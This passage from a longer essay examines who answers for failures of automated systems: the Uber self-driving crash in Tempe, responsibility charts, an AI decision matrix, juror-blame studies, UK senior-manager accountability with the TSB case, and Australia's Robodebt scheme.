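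The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the braking system had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested the same model on a closed course and found that it either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

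Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other noted the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for making notes and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). After the change, Uber's driver had an extra task and no colleague who would have noticed the driver watching a television show.

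A camera in each car faced the driver, but managers seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules. They retrained nine and fired the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

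Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no document stating who had to assess risks. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

Arizona also relied on the driver. Companies testing empty cars had to declare that the cars met a few basic requirements, but companies testing with a person on board had to meet only the rules for ordinary traffic.

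### The case against the driver

Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its data show she had not touched it, and the streaming company's records show the programme played throughout the drive.

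The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Darkness is a weak excuse, even though Herzberg becomes visible on the car's video only about two seconds before impact. Four nights later, a police officer in the same car could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. That test was easier than the real drive because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to expect someone, but investigators at the scene also found that the street lights lit the crossing well enough.

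Vasquez knew the rules. Uber had banned phones and trained her for three weeks, and the course covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks.

In Vasquez's defence, people tend to watch a reliable machine less closely, which researchers call automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times. That could explain why her attention drifted, but it explains less well why she started a television show before she set off.

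The NTSB does not assign legal blame. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of protection against complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. The plea agreement allowed the conviction to become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

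Uber faced no criminal charges. Yavapai County prosecutors reviewed the case and said in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can protect automated systems in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

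One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank. Operators misjudged the level by inferring it from another tank, and they shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, although the designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

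In the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The machine's display showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and the technicians could not have known otherwise. Elish also points out that the public heard about these accidents only after months of inquiry. She expects crumple zones to form mainly right after widely reported accidents. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

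Vasquez had more control than those technicians. Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation and left open whether Vasquez had been looking at the car's tablet. The final evidence is worse for her, since she had a clear view and a working brake, and probably would have had enough time to react if she had been watching.

The concept fits the distribution of blame better. Hu and colleagues propose measuring each party's causal contribution. Herzberg would probably have survived if either Vasquez had watched the road or Uber had left Volvo's braking system on. Both contributed heavily, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. This is partly because it is hard to prove that a company committed a crime, and a decision not to prosecute does not show that the company's choices were safe. Vasquez deserved part of the blame, but the people who removed the other safeguards largely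 avoided blame for their part.

### A responsibility chart for the test car

Organizations often try to prevent such disputes with a responsibility matrix, a chart that assigns roles in each task to people. The most common version is called RACI, after its four roles:

- **Responsible:** does the work.
- **Accountable:** answers for the result and usually approves it.
- **Consulted:** gives advice beforehand.
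- **Informed:** hears about the outcome.

Each task must have exactly one accountable person, so that two managers cannot each assume the other is handling it. Several people can be responsible for the same task, and one person can be both responsible and accountable. An organization adapting the chart to AI can mark software as responsible for work it does, but the accountable party should still be a person, because software cannot answer for the result.

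Uber had no such plan for safety. The hypothetical chart below shows what it might have drawn for a test drive. The chart is based on Uber's operating procedures, which relied on the driver as the main protection in an emergency.

| Task | Software | Safety driver | Supervisor | Engineering manager | Head of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | – | A, R | I | – | – |
| Recognize people and predict their movements | R | A | – | C | – |
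| Brake in an emergency | R | A, R | – | C | I |
| Check that the driver is paying attention | – | I | R | – | A |

The chart follows the rules, with one A in every row. The next table compares it with what people could know and do.

| Task | Who had the information | Time available | Who had the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | The driver, who had a clear view | The whole drive | The driver, by putting away her phone |
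| Recognize people and predict their movements | The engineers, who knew the design | Months | The engineers, by changing the software |
| Brake in an emergency | The driver could see Herzberg but got no warning when the software predicted a crash | Two to four seconds if attentive; 0.2 seconds after the alert | The driver, with the pedal; the engineers, through the braking rules |
| Check that the driver is paying attention | Managers, who had the recordings | About nine months | Managers, by watching recordings or restoring the second person |

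It was fair to make the driver accountable for watching the road but not for recognizing people, because her tablet, which showed the route and the car's movement, did not show how the software had classified Herzberg. Responsibility for emergency braking should have been split, since she controlled the pedal and the engineers decided when the software would brake. The chart's last row names the right person, but the check rarely happened. Because a chart only sets out a plan, an investigator also needs records to find out whether anyone followed it.

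Like the PxDx claims log, the chart starts too late to include Uber's decisions to remove the second person and disable Volvo's braking.

These comparisons suggest that a responsibility chart should never list someone as accountable for a step they cannot see, stop or change. The Therac-25 technicians could not see the overdose. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but, as Elish puts it, lacked the information or authority to correct it. By this standard, Vasquez could be listed as accountable for watching the road but not for the software's design.

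In the test, "cannot see" has to mean that a person could not have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise, a manager who never watches the recordings could escape responsibility by saying that he could not see the problem. A brake pedal also gives its user little control if the system leaves only a fraction of a second to press it. And because RACI allows only one accountable person per task, a broad task such as "prevent collisions" will hide everyone else's part in it. Splitting the task into design, staffing, supervision and driving would give each part an owner who can do something about it.

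Many of Uber's changes after the crash followed these lines. It returned to two people per car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It kept Volvo's braking active, removed the one-second wait and created a separate safety department. It also let any employee ask for testing to stop, which gave drivers some power over decisions they previously had to accept. In Uber's simulation, its later software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, although the engineers already knew the details of the crash they had to prevent.

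### Allocating decisions by ambiguity and risk

A responsibility chart records who does what but gives no guidance on which decisions to hand to AI. In June 2026, Sebastian, Weill and colleagues at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) and the University of Münster proposed the AI Decision Matrix to guide that choice in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much damage a wrong answer would do and how hard it would be to reverse).

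The main example is One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. In the matrix, "consequential" describes only high-risk decisions with a fairly clear answer, a narrower meaning than usual.

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a person monitors patterns | Grouping customers for marketing |
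| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits; people monitor it and handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI experiment together | Generating ideas for a campaign |
| Strategic | High | High | Executives lead; AI supplies analysis and options | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The matrix also divides each decision into framing, acting and learning from the result. At One NZ, for example, leaders framed customer service decisions by ruling that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. Staff then used that limit to work out which interactions an agent could handle alone.

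One NZ requires every agent it deploys to have a named business owner who is accountable for its results. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records. A finance leader who worked in the AI and data team built the agent and managed it day to day with engineers. In RACI terms, the chief financial officer was accountable and the finance leader was responsible. This arrangement is sensible if the chief financial officer can stop the agent and regularly sees its errors. Otherwise, an investigator would know whom to ask, but the finance leader would have most of the real authority. One NZ's ownership rule is company policy, whereas British financial regulation imposes legal duties on named managers.

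The evidence behind the matrix is limited. Sebastian and colleagues drew on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law. (The note under their diagram says 29 interviews.) The material on One NZ comes from earlier CISR research, an interview with its chief AI and data officer, and information the company approved for publication. Member companies fund CISR. The interviews can show how executives think about dividing decisions, but the study does not compare companies that use the matrix with companies that don't. It also does not report what happened when an agent made a serious mistake, or what employees below the executives thought of the arrangement.

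The Tempe crash shows a weakness in the matrix's advice to have AI act on consequential decisions while a person monitors it and handles exceptions. That role is much like the job Uber gave Vasquez. A company that follows this advice also has to work out whether the person will still be paying attention after 73 uneventful runs, and whether they will have enough time to handle an exception. One NZ reduces the danger by trying new agents on small groups of customers first. It also has an easier task than Uber, because staff can usually correct a wrong phone plan the next day.

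### Experiments on who gets the blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, as in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less than they did when it alone was at fault. Awad and colleagues warned that if juries decide such cases, manufacturers could face too little pressure to fix faulty software.

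More recent experiments have studied doctors, often in cases where the AI was right. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, 1,334 US adults acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 of them read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. Each participant answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient.

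The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One version did not mention AI, and the other four each gave participants different information about it. The radiologist fared worst when AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post by AZmed, which sells radiology AI software, reports that 72.9 percent of jurors ruled against the radiologist in that situation.

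Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. This makes sense because a radiologist who receives many false alarms has to dismiss most of them, and a juror who hears only about the one correct alarm doesn't know about the others. A hospital that wants to judge its doctors fairly would therefore need to record the AI's error rates as well as each time a doctor disagrees with it.

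A follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026 changed the order of work. In the scenario, which AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury. The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions:

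| Version | What the radiologist did | Share who found a breach of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Single read | Looked at the scan once, after AI had flagged it | Nearly 75% |
| Double read | Looked before seeing the AI's result, then again after the flag | 53% |

The figures come from Penn State, where one of the researchers works. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

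The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, and the radiologist who looked twice was wrong both times. Jurors may have treated the first look as evidence of independent judgment, or the second as evidence of effort. An investigator would instead value the first look because, like the call notes in Allegheny County, it can create a record of a person's view before the AI could influence it.

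These experiments are simpler than a trial. Participants read a short summary alone, without expert witnesses or a jury room, and finding a breach of duty is only part of deciding a malpractice case. The yes-or-no question was also only about the radiologist, so the results do not show how jurors would divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the software company. Studies of other workplaces disagree about whether people blame the technology chief, the vendor or the board, according to Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*

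In an interview with AJMC (2026), the law professor Brian Sheppard said he suspected that companies developing AI tools would be in a better position to protect themselves from liability. If he is right, doctors and hospitals could bear more of the liability when a doctor and an AI disagree. The double-read experiment suggests that a radiologist's share may depend partly on the workflow, which the hospital often chooses. Radiologists can fairly be held responsible for how carefully they read a scan, but the hospital should be responsible for a rule that allows them only one look, after the AI has given its answer.

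## Named senior managers in British finance

One NZ chose to give each of its AI agents a named owner, but the law requires British banks and insurers to name the individuals who answer for their main activities and tell regulators who they are. This rule, called named accountability, comes from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The UK introduced the regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis had left little confidence in the industry's oversight, and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

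Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

### A map of who answers for what

Before a firm appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer, it normally needs approval from a regulator, which checks whether the candidate is fit for the job. The firm also submits a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person will answer for. Regulators set some of these responsibilities. The Bank of England says firms must allocate certain "prescribed responsibilities" to senior managers, including compliance with the Prudential Regulation Authority's rules on outsourcing.

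Banks, insurers and the largest of the other firms also keep a responsibilities map, a single document that shows how the individual statements fit together, who reports to whom and what each committee does. The map should show any activity that nobody is in charge of. Firms must certify each year that more junior staff who could seriously harm customers or the firm are fit for their roles.

These documents give an investigator a name to start with, whereas the grantees in the humanities case had to go to court to get one. But the documents describe responsibilities only broadly. A statement that puts a director in charge of retail lending does not show who set the score below which a model rejects a loan application.

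Senior managers must also take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. When the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the manager responsible for that area only if it shows that the manager did less than someone in that position could reasonably be expected to do.

### Who answers for AI

No senior management function is dedicated to AI. According to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide by the recruiter FD Capital, regulators consulted on creating one but accepted the industry's objection that existing roles were sufficient. Technology's Legal Edge's *FCA and PRA AI update* (2024) explains that at larger firms, a senior manager who is accountable for a business area is also accountable for the AI used in it. The head of lending, for example, is accountable for the loan model.

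The chief operations function is usually responsible for technology, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects it to receive much of the attention. Chief risk officers have a part too. The PRA tells banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. This is probably the closest the regime comes to an AI role.

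The arrangement stops the head of lending from blaming a bad loan model on "the AI person", but it can leave one model with several owners. GLACIS, a software vendor, cites a 2024 survey by the regulators in which 84 percent of firms had an individual accountable for AI. Firms in the survey often listed three or more accountable people or bodies, which a RACI chart would not allow.

### The TSB migration

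The closest precedent involved a manager who relied on a supplier's assurances about a complex system, though not an AI system. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new IT platform over one weekend. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and the bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

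The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out the case against Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish parent. SABIS built the platform, was to run it, and depended on further suppliers. Before joining TSB, Abarca was chief executive of SABIS's Spanish business.

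The PRA found fault with several of his steps:

- TSB had moved a few services early, and problems had followed each time. Abarca did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the rest.
- About two weeks before the migration, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter described expectations instead of completed work. Abarca relied on it without enough investigation or challenge.
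- SABIS's own suppliers had also confirmed that they were ready, but with caveats. Abarca did not verify that SABIS had examined those confirmations critically.
- In his written attestation, he gave the letter a single paragraph, which stated without explanation that TSB could rely on it. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

The PRA set the fine at £116,600, then reduced it by 30 percent to £81,620 because he settled early. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

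Most of the technical faults were in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA expected Abarca to obtain better evidence from the people who could find such faults, not to find them himself. He also had the power to act on that evidence, since he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017. He is therefore a poor example of a moral crumple zone. The PRA used his statement of responsibilities to identify whom to investigate, and the letter, the attestation and the board papers to establish what he had done.

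### A lender with a bought-in model

Suppose a British bank buys a credit model. In March the vendor updates it, and the new version misreads irregular income. The bank then refuses many self-employed applicants who meet its own lending criteria, and nobody notices until September.

A wrong refusal does not automatically break a rule, because banks have no general duty to lend. The regulator would first have to show that the bank committed a breach, such as supervising the vendor poorly or failing to meet the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It would then look for the responsible manager. The statements might make the head of lending responsible for the decisions and the chief operations officer responsible for the vendor's contract, and each manager might say that checking the update was the other's job. TSB had also split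 responsibility for outsourcing between two senior managers, but it had clearly made Abarca responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

The next question is whether the manager took reasonable steps. The table adapts the PRA's criticisms of Abarca.

| Criticism in the TSB case | Equivalent at the lender | Evidence in the manager's favor |
|---|---|---|
| He relied on the supplier's letter | She accepts the vendor's accuracy report, which is based on other lenders' customers | A test on the bank's own past applications |
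| He did not verify the checks on SABIS's suppliers | She does not ask how the vendor checks the income data it buys | The vendor's test results for that data, and the bank's questions about them |
| He did not have SABIS reassessed after early problems | She does not have the model retested after the update or the first complaints | A dated retest, with authority to go back to the old version |
| The board did not see the letter | She tells the board that the vendor has confirmed the model's accuracy | Board papers that include the results and their limits |

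None of this requires her to understand the model's mathematics. She could ask experienced loan officers to decide a random sample of refused applications again without seeing the model's answer. If 5 percent of refusals were wrong, the chance that a sample of 60 contained at least one wrong refusal would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If the error affected a small group and only 0.5 percent of refusals were wrong, the chance would drop to 26 percent. She would therefore need separate samples for groups such as the self-employed, and somebody would have to identify those groups first.

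If she tested the model when the bank bought it but ignored the update, her position would be close to Abarca's. If she ordered sensible monthly samples that happened to miss the error, she probably took reasonable steps, although the applicants were no better off. The comparison is imperfect because everyone at TSB knew the migration was dangerous, while a vendor may update a model every few weeks with little notice. The FCA's October 2026 guidance addressed this kind of dependence, warning of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

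### How much must a manager understand?

In late 2025 the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the regulator did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. The FCA preferred to rely on existing duties, including those of senior managers. Part of its reasoning, quoted by GLACIS, was that the technology changes every three to six months, so detailed rules would become outdated. Many in the industry agreed. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* points out that new standards would overlap with already extensive rules.

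In its report of 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized a "wait and see" approach and called for guidance by the end of the year on how far senior managers should understand the systems they oversee (Reuters, 2026). The committee also wanted the FCA to specify the level of assurance it expects from managers when AI harms consumers. The FCA acknowledged firms' worries about accountability but maintained that firms must establish clear lines of responsibility for harmful results, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

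The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, to review the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and found that no firm wanted to change the accountability model. Mills agreed that the model still applies, but warned that accountability becomes harder to trace as people hand over more of the work to AI. He describes five roles a person can have. The lending examples in the table are invented.

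| Person's role | Division of work | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An officer has it summarize a file |
| Collaborator | The person and AI plan and act together | They work through a complicated application |
| Consultant | AI recommends, the person decides | An officer accepts or rejects a recommended refusal |
| Approver | AI prepares actions, the person authorizes them | An officer signs a batch of refusals |
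| Observer | AI acts within limits, the person monitors results | The system refuses applicants and a manager reviews monthly figures |

Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the review considers the regime effective in the first three roles and does not recommend a new senior management function. Aveni's *Mills Review findings*, a vendor's summary, says the regime is strained in the last two, where meaningful human control is difficult to prove. Mills presents much of this as a change coming by 2030, but a lender that automatically refuses applicants above a risk limit, like the fictitious one in the provenance study, already has a manager in the observer's role.

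On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Governance and accountability was one of three main areas, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A month later David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the findings shed "little light on regulatory expectations" (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA issued expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the message as a reminder that a firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

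The FCA has been clear about who answers for AI, but how much a manager has to do is less settled. CMS's *The Mills Review* calls the meaning of "reasonable steps" for autonomous systems an open question. The law firm HSF Kramer advises firms to monitor results continuously, track whether a model's performance is deteriorating, and keep evidence of the steps their senior managers took.

Abarca's case suggests that managers can answer for a technical system they could not build, provided they can get independent evidence about it and stop it. If a vendor refuses to allow testing, the reasonable step may be not to buy the model. Still, the objection that nobody can supervise a model they do not understand is partly right. In the regulators' 2024 survey, 46 percent of firms only partially understood the AI they used. The objection is stronger for an approver who must authorize hundreds of actions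 a day, because each action may need its own evidence.

Hong Kong's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, has been more specific. It already required firms to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including information technology, though, as in Britain, there is no separate manager for AI. In a November 2024 circular on generative AI language models, it made senior management responsible for ensuring that suitably competent staff from the business, risk, compliance and technology teams oversee the models. This partly answers the Treasury Committee's question, since the manager's staff can supply the expertise. The circular also classes investment advice as a high-risk use and requires a person to check the model's output for accuracy before it reaches a client.

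### Does personal liability change behavior?

When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behavior. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator and the survey had no comparison group.

An older natural experiment gives more convincing evidence about liability in general. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when a bank's failure could cost its managers their personal wealth. New marital property laws protected part of a household's wealth, but only if the couple married after the laws changed. Banks whose managers married after the change, and so had less to lose, borrowed more relative to their capital and suffered larger losses in the depression of the 1870s. Those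 bankers risked much more than a modest fine, so the British regime may have a considerably smaller effect.

Tsetis (2026), the co-founder of a supplements company who now invests in AI, recalls in the opinion piece *Giorgos Tsetis* that personal liability made him worry about risks missing from the safety checklist and ensure that problems reached him early. This is one person's recollection, but hearing about problems early would have been useful at TSB.

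Critics reply that managers have little to fear because regulators bring few cases. Denis O'Connor, writing for a legal publisher, called Abarca's fine a "relatively rare example" of action against an individual under the regime. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* describes it as the first fine of its kind that the law firm knew of. Regulators had fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case concerned his own behavior, while Abarca's concerned his supervision of a supplier.

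The PRA said that penalizing Abarca emphasized the importance of reasonable steps, so it evidently expected the case to influence other managers, and it may have. There could be few fines because managers are careful or because regulators seldom investigate. The number of fines also leaves out any weak candidates whom the approval process leads firms to drop before a regulator refuses them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval rate had the same gap.

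Delay is a clearer weakness. Abarca's fine came five years after the migration, and a bank might replace its loan model several times in that period. Enforcement may soon increase. In October 2026, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers were warning of a crackdown after the FCA found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms.

### Less paperwork, and perhaps a thinner map

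The complaint about paperwork is better supported. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarizes 58 responses to a government consultation. Large firms described doing thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents considered the certificates a formality. Others complained that they had to update statements of responsibilities for temporary cover or small changes in reporting lines. A manager who fears a fine may also collect reassuring documents instead of asking difficult questions. SABIS's letter was such a document, and relying on it did not protect Abarca.

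The government, the FCA and the PRA want to halve the regime's administrative burden. The regulators published a first set of rule changes in April 2026. The government also plans to remove the certification requirement from legislation, let firms make some senior appointments without prior approval, and repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities. The regulators could then write lighter rules of their own. The government's changes need an act of Parliament, and it has promised to introduce a bill when parliamentary time allows. Managers appointed without prior approval would still have the same duties.

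Some respondents worried that having fewer senior roles would leave gaps in accountability, and that looser rules on statements would blur who is responsible for what. AI makes the second worry more serious. If the bank's head of lending was on leave when the vendor updated the model in March, an investigator needs to know who was covering for her that day. Several respondents suggested that firms could record minor changes internally without sending regulators a new statement each time. That would remove much of the paperwork and still show who was responsible, provided the new rules require firms to keep those records for as long as a refused applicant could complain.

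## Robodebt and the officials named to answer for government AI

Governments have begun to name officials who answer for the government's use of AI, much as British regulators name managers at banks. An unusually well-documented failure in Australia provides a test for such rules. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used an automated calculation to claim debts from people who had received welfare benefits. The calculation was unreliable and had no legal basis. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

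A Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) reported on Robodebt in July 2023, after obtaining more than 958,000 government documents and hearing 115 witnesses. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), shows who proposed, approved and defended the scheme, and what happened to each warning that it was unlawful.

### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Employers reported a person's total earnings to the tax office for a period of employment, and could give that period as the whole financial year. Robodebt's software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

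Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. If her employer's record covers the whole year, the software calculates:

**assumed income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight**

To turn this into a debt, suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented.)

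| Part of the year | Actual pay per fortnight | Assumed pay | Benefit she received | Benefit the software would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | Not relevant, as she claimed nothing |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$550 | A$100 |

The software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

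If the employer had given the dates of the job, the software would have found no debt in her case. Even with accurate dates, though, people with irregular work would have looked overpaid if they earned A$2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next while on benefits throughout.

Robodebt used a simple rule, not machine learning. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, made this point in *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (Centre for Augmented Reasoning, 2023), describing the scheme as human decisions applied at scale. He is right about the technology, but the case still matters for AI because the harm came from the arrangements people made around the calculation, and they could make the same ones around a more sophisticated model.

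### The checks that officials removed

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. A mismatch used to start an inquiry. Each year, compliance officers picked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, read them, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked their employers for detailed pay records.

Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without an officer investigating it. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken its officers about 43 years at the old rate. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters.

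The burden of proof moved to the recipients, who had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. If they did not reply, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact, so officials could have predicted how often the software would use averaging. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those processed by the online system.

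Some people had moved house and never received the letter. Others logged on and confirmed a correct annual total, unaware that the software would spread it over fortnights when they had not worked. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so a person who suspected an error would have struggled to find it.

### The warning that vanished from the Cabinet proposal

DHS employees devised the scheme in late 2014, and some of them had doubts. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director, Tenille Collins, who was uneasy that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt he had no time.

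Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare law, also saw the problem. They advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with legislation that required actual fortnightly income. At first, DHS officials passed this warning on to ministers, as they should have. In a February 2015 briefing, they told Marise Payne and Scott Morrison that DSS thought the scheme needed a change in the law. On 20 February Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislation.

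By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and claimed that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

The Royal Commission thought, based on ordinary planning documents, that the scheme could not have genuinely changed in those eleven days. The February briefing and the March proposal contained the same number of reviews, 866,857, and almost the same savings, A$1.2 billion and A$1.1 billion. The Commission reasoned that officials could not have expected those savings if they had given up averaging and gone back to checking files.

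The ministers on the committee held the decision right, but the proposal omitted the fact most likely to make them refuse. Morrison's position differed because he had read the earlier briefing.

### Four years of further warnings

After the scheme went online, the legal objections reached many people who could have acted on them.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the responsible minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
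| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined whether the scheme was lawful | DSS supplied a new in-house legal opinion in favour of averaging, which cited no statute or case |
| From 2017 | Members of a tribunal that reviews government decisions ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | DHS corrected the individual cases and continued |
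| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejected averaging | DSS never had the draft finalized and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that they could find no legal basis for a debt under challenge in court | DHS recalculated that debt to zero and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence | The government announced the end of the practice in November |

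The Ombudsman's investigation was probably the best chance to stop Robodebt early. DSS at first gave the Ombudsman only the new opinion. When he pressed for older advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and said DHS had since changed its plan to let people correct the tax data. The plan had always included that step. The Ombudsman relied on the department's explanation and reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report to everyone who questioned the scheme.

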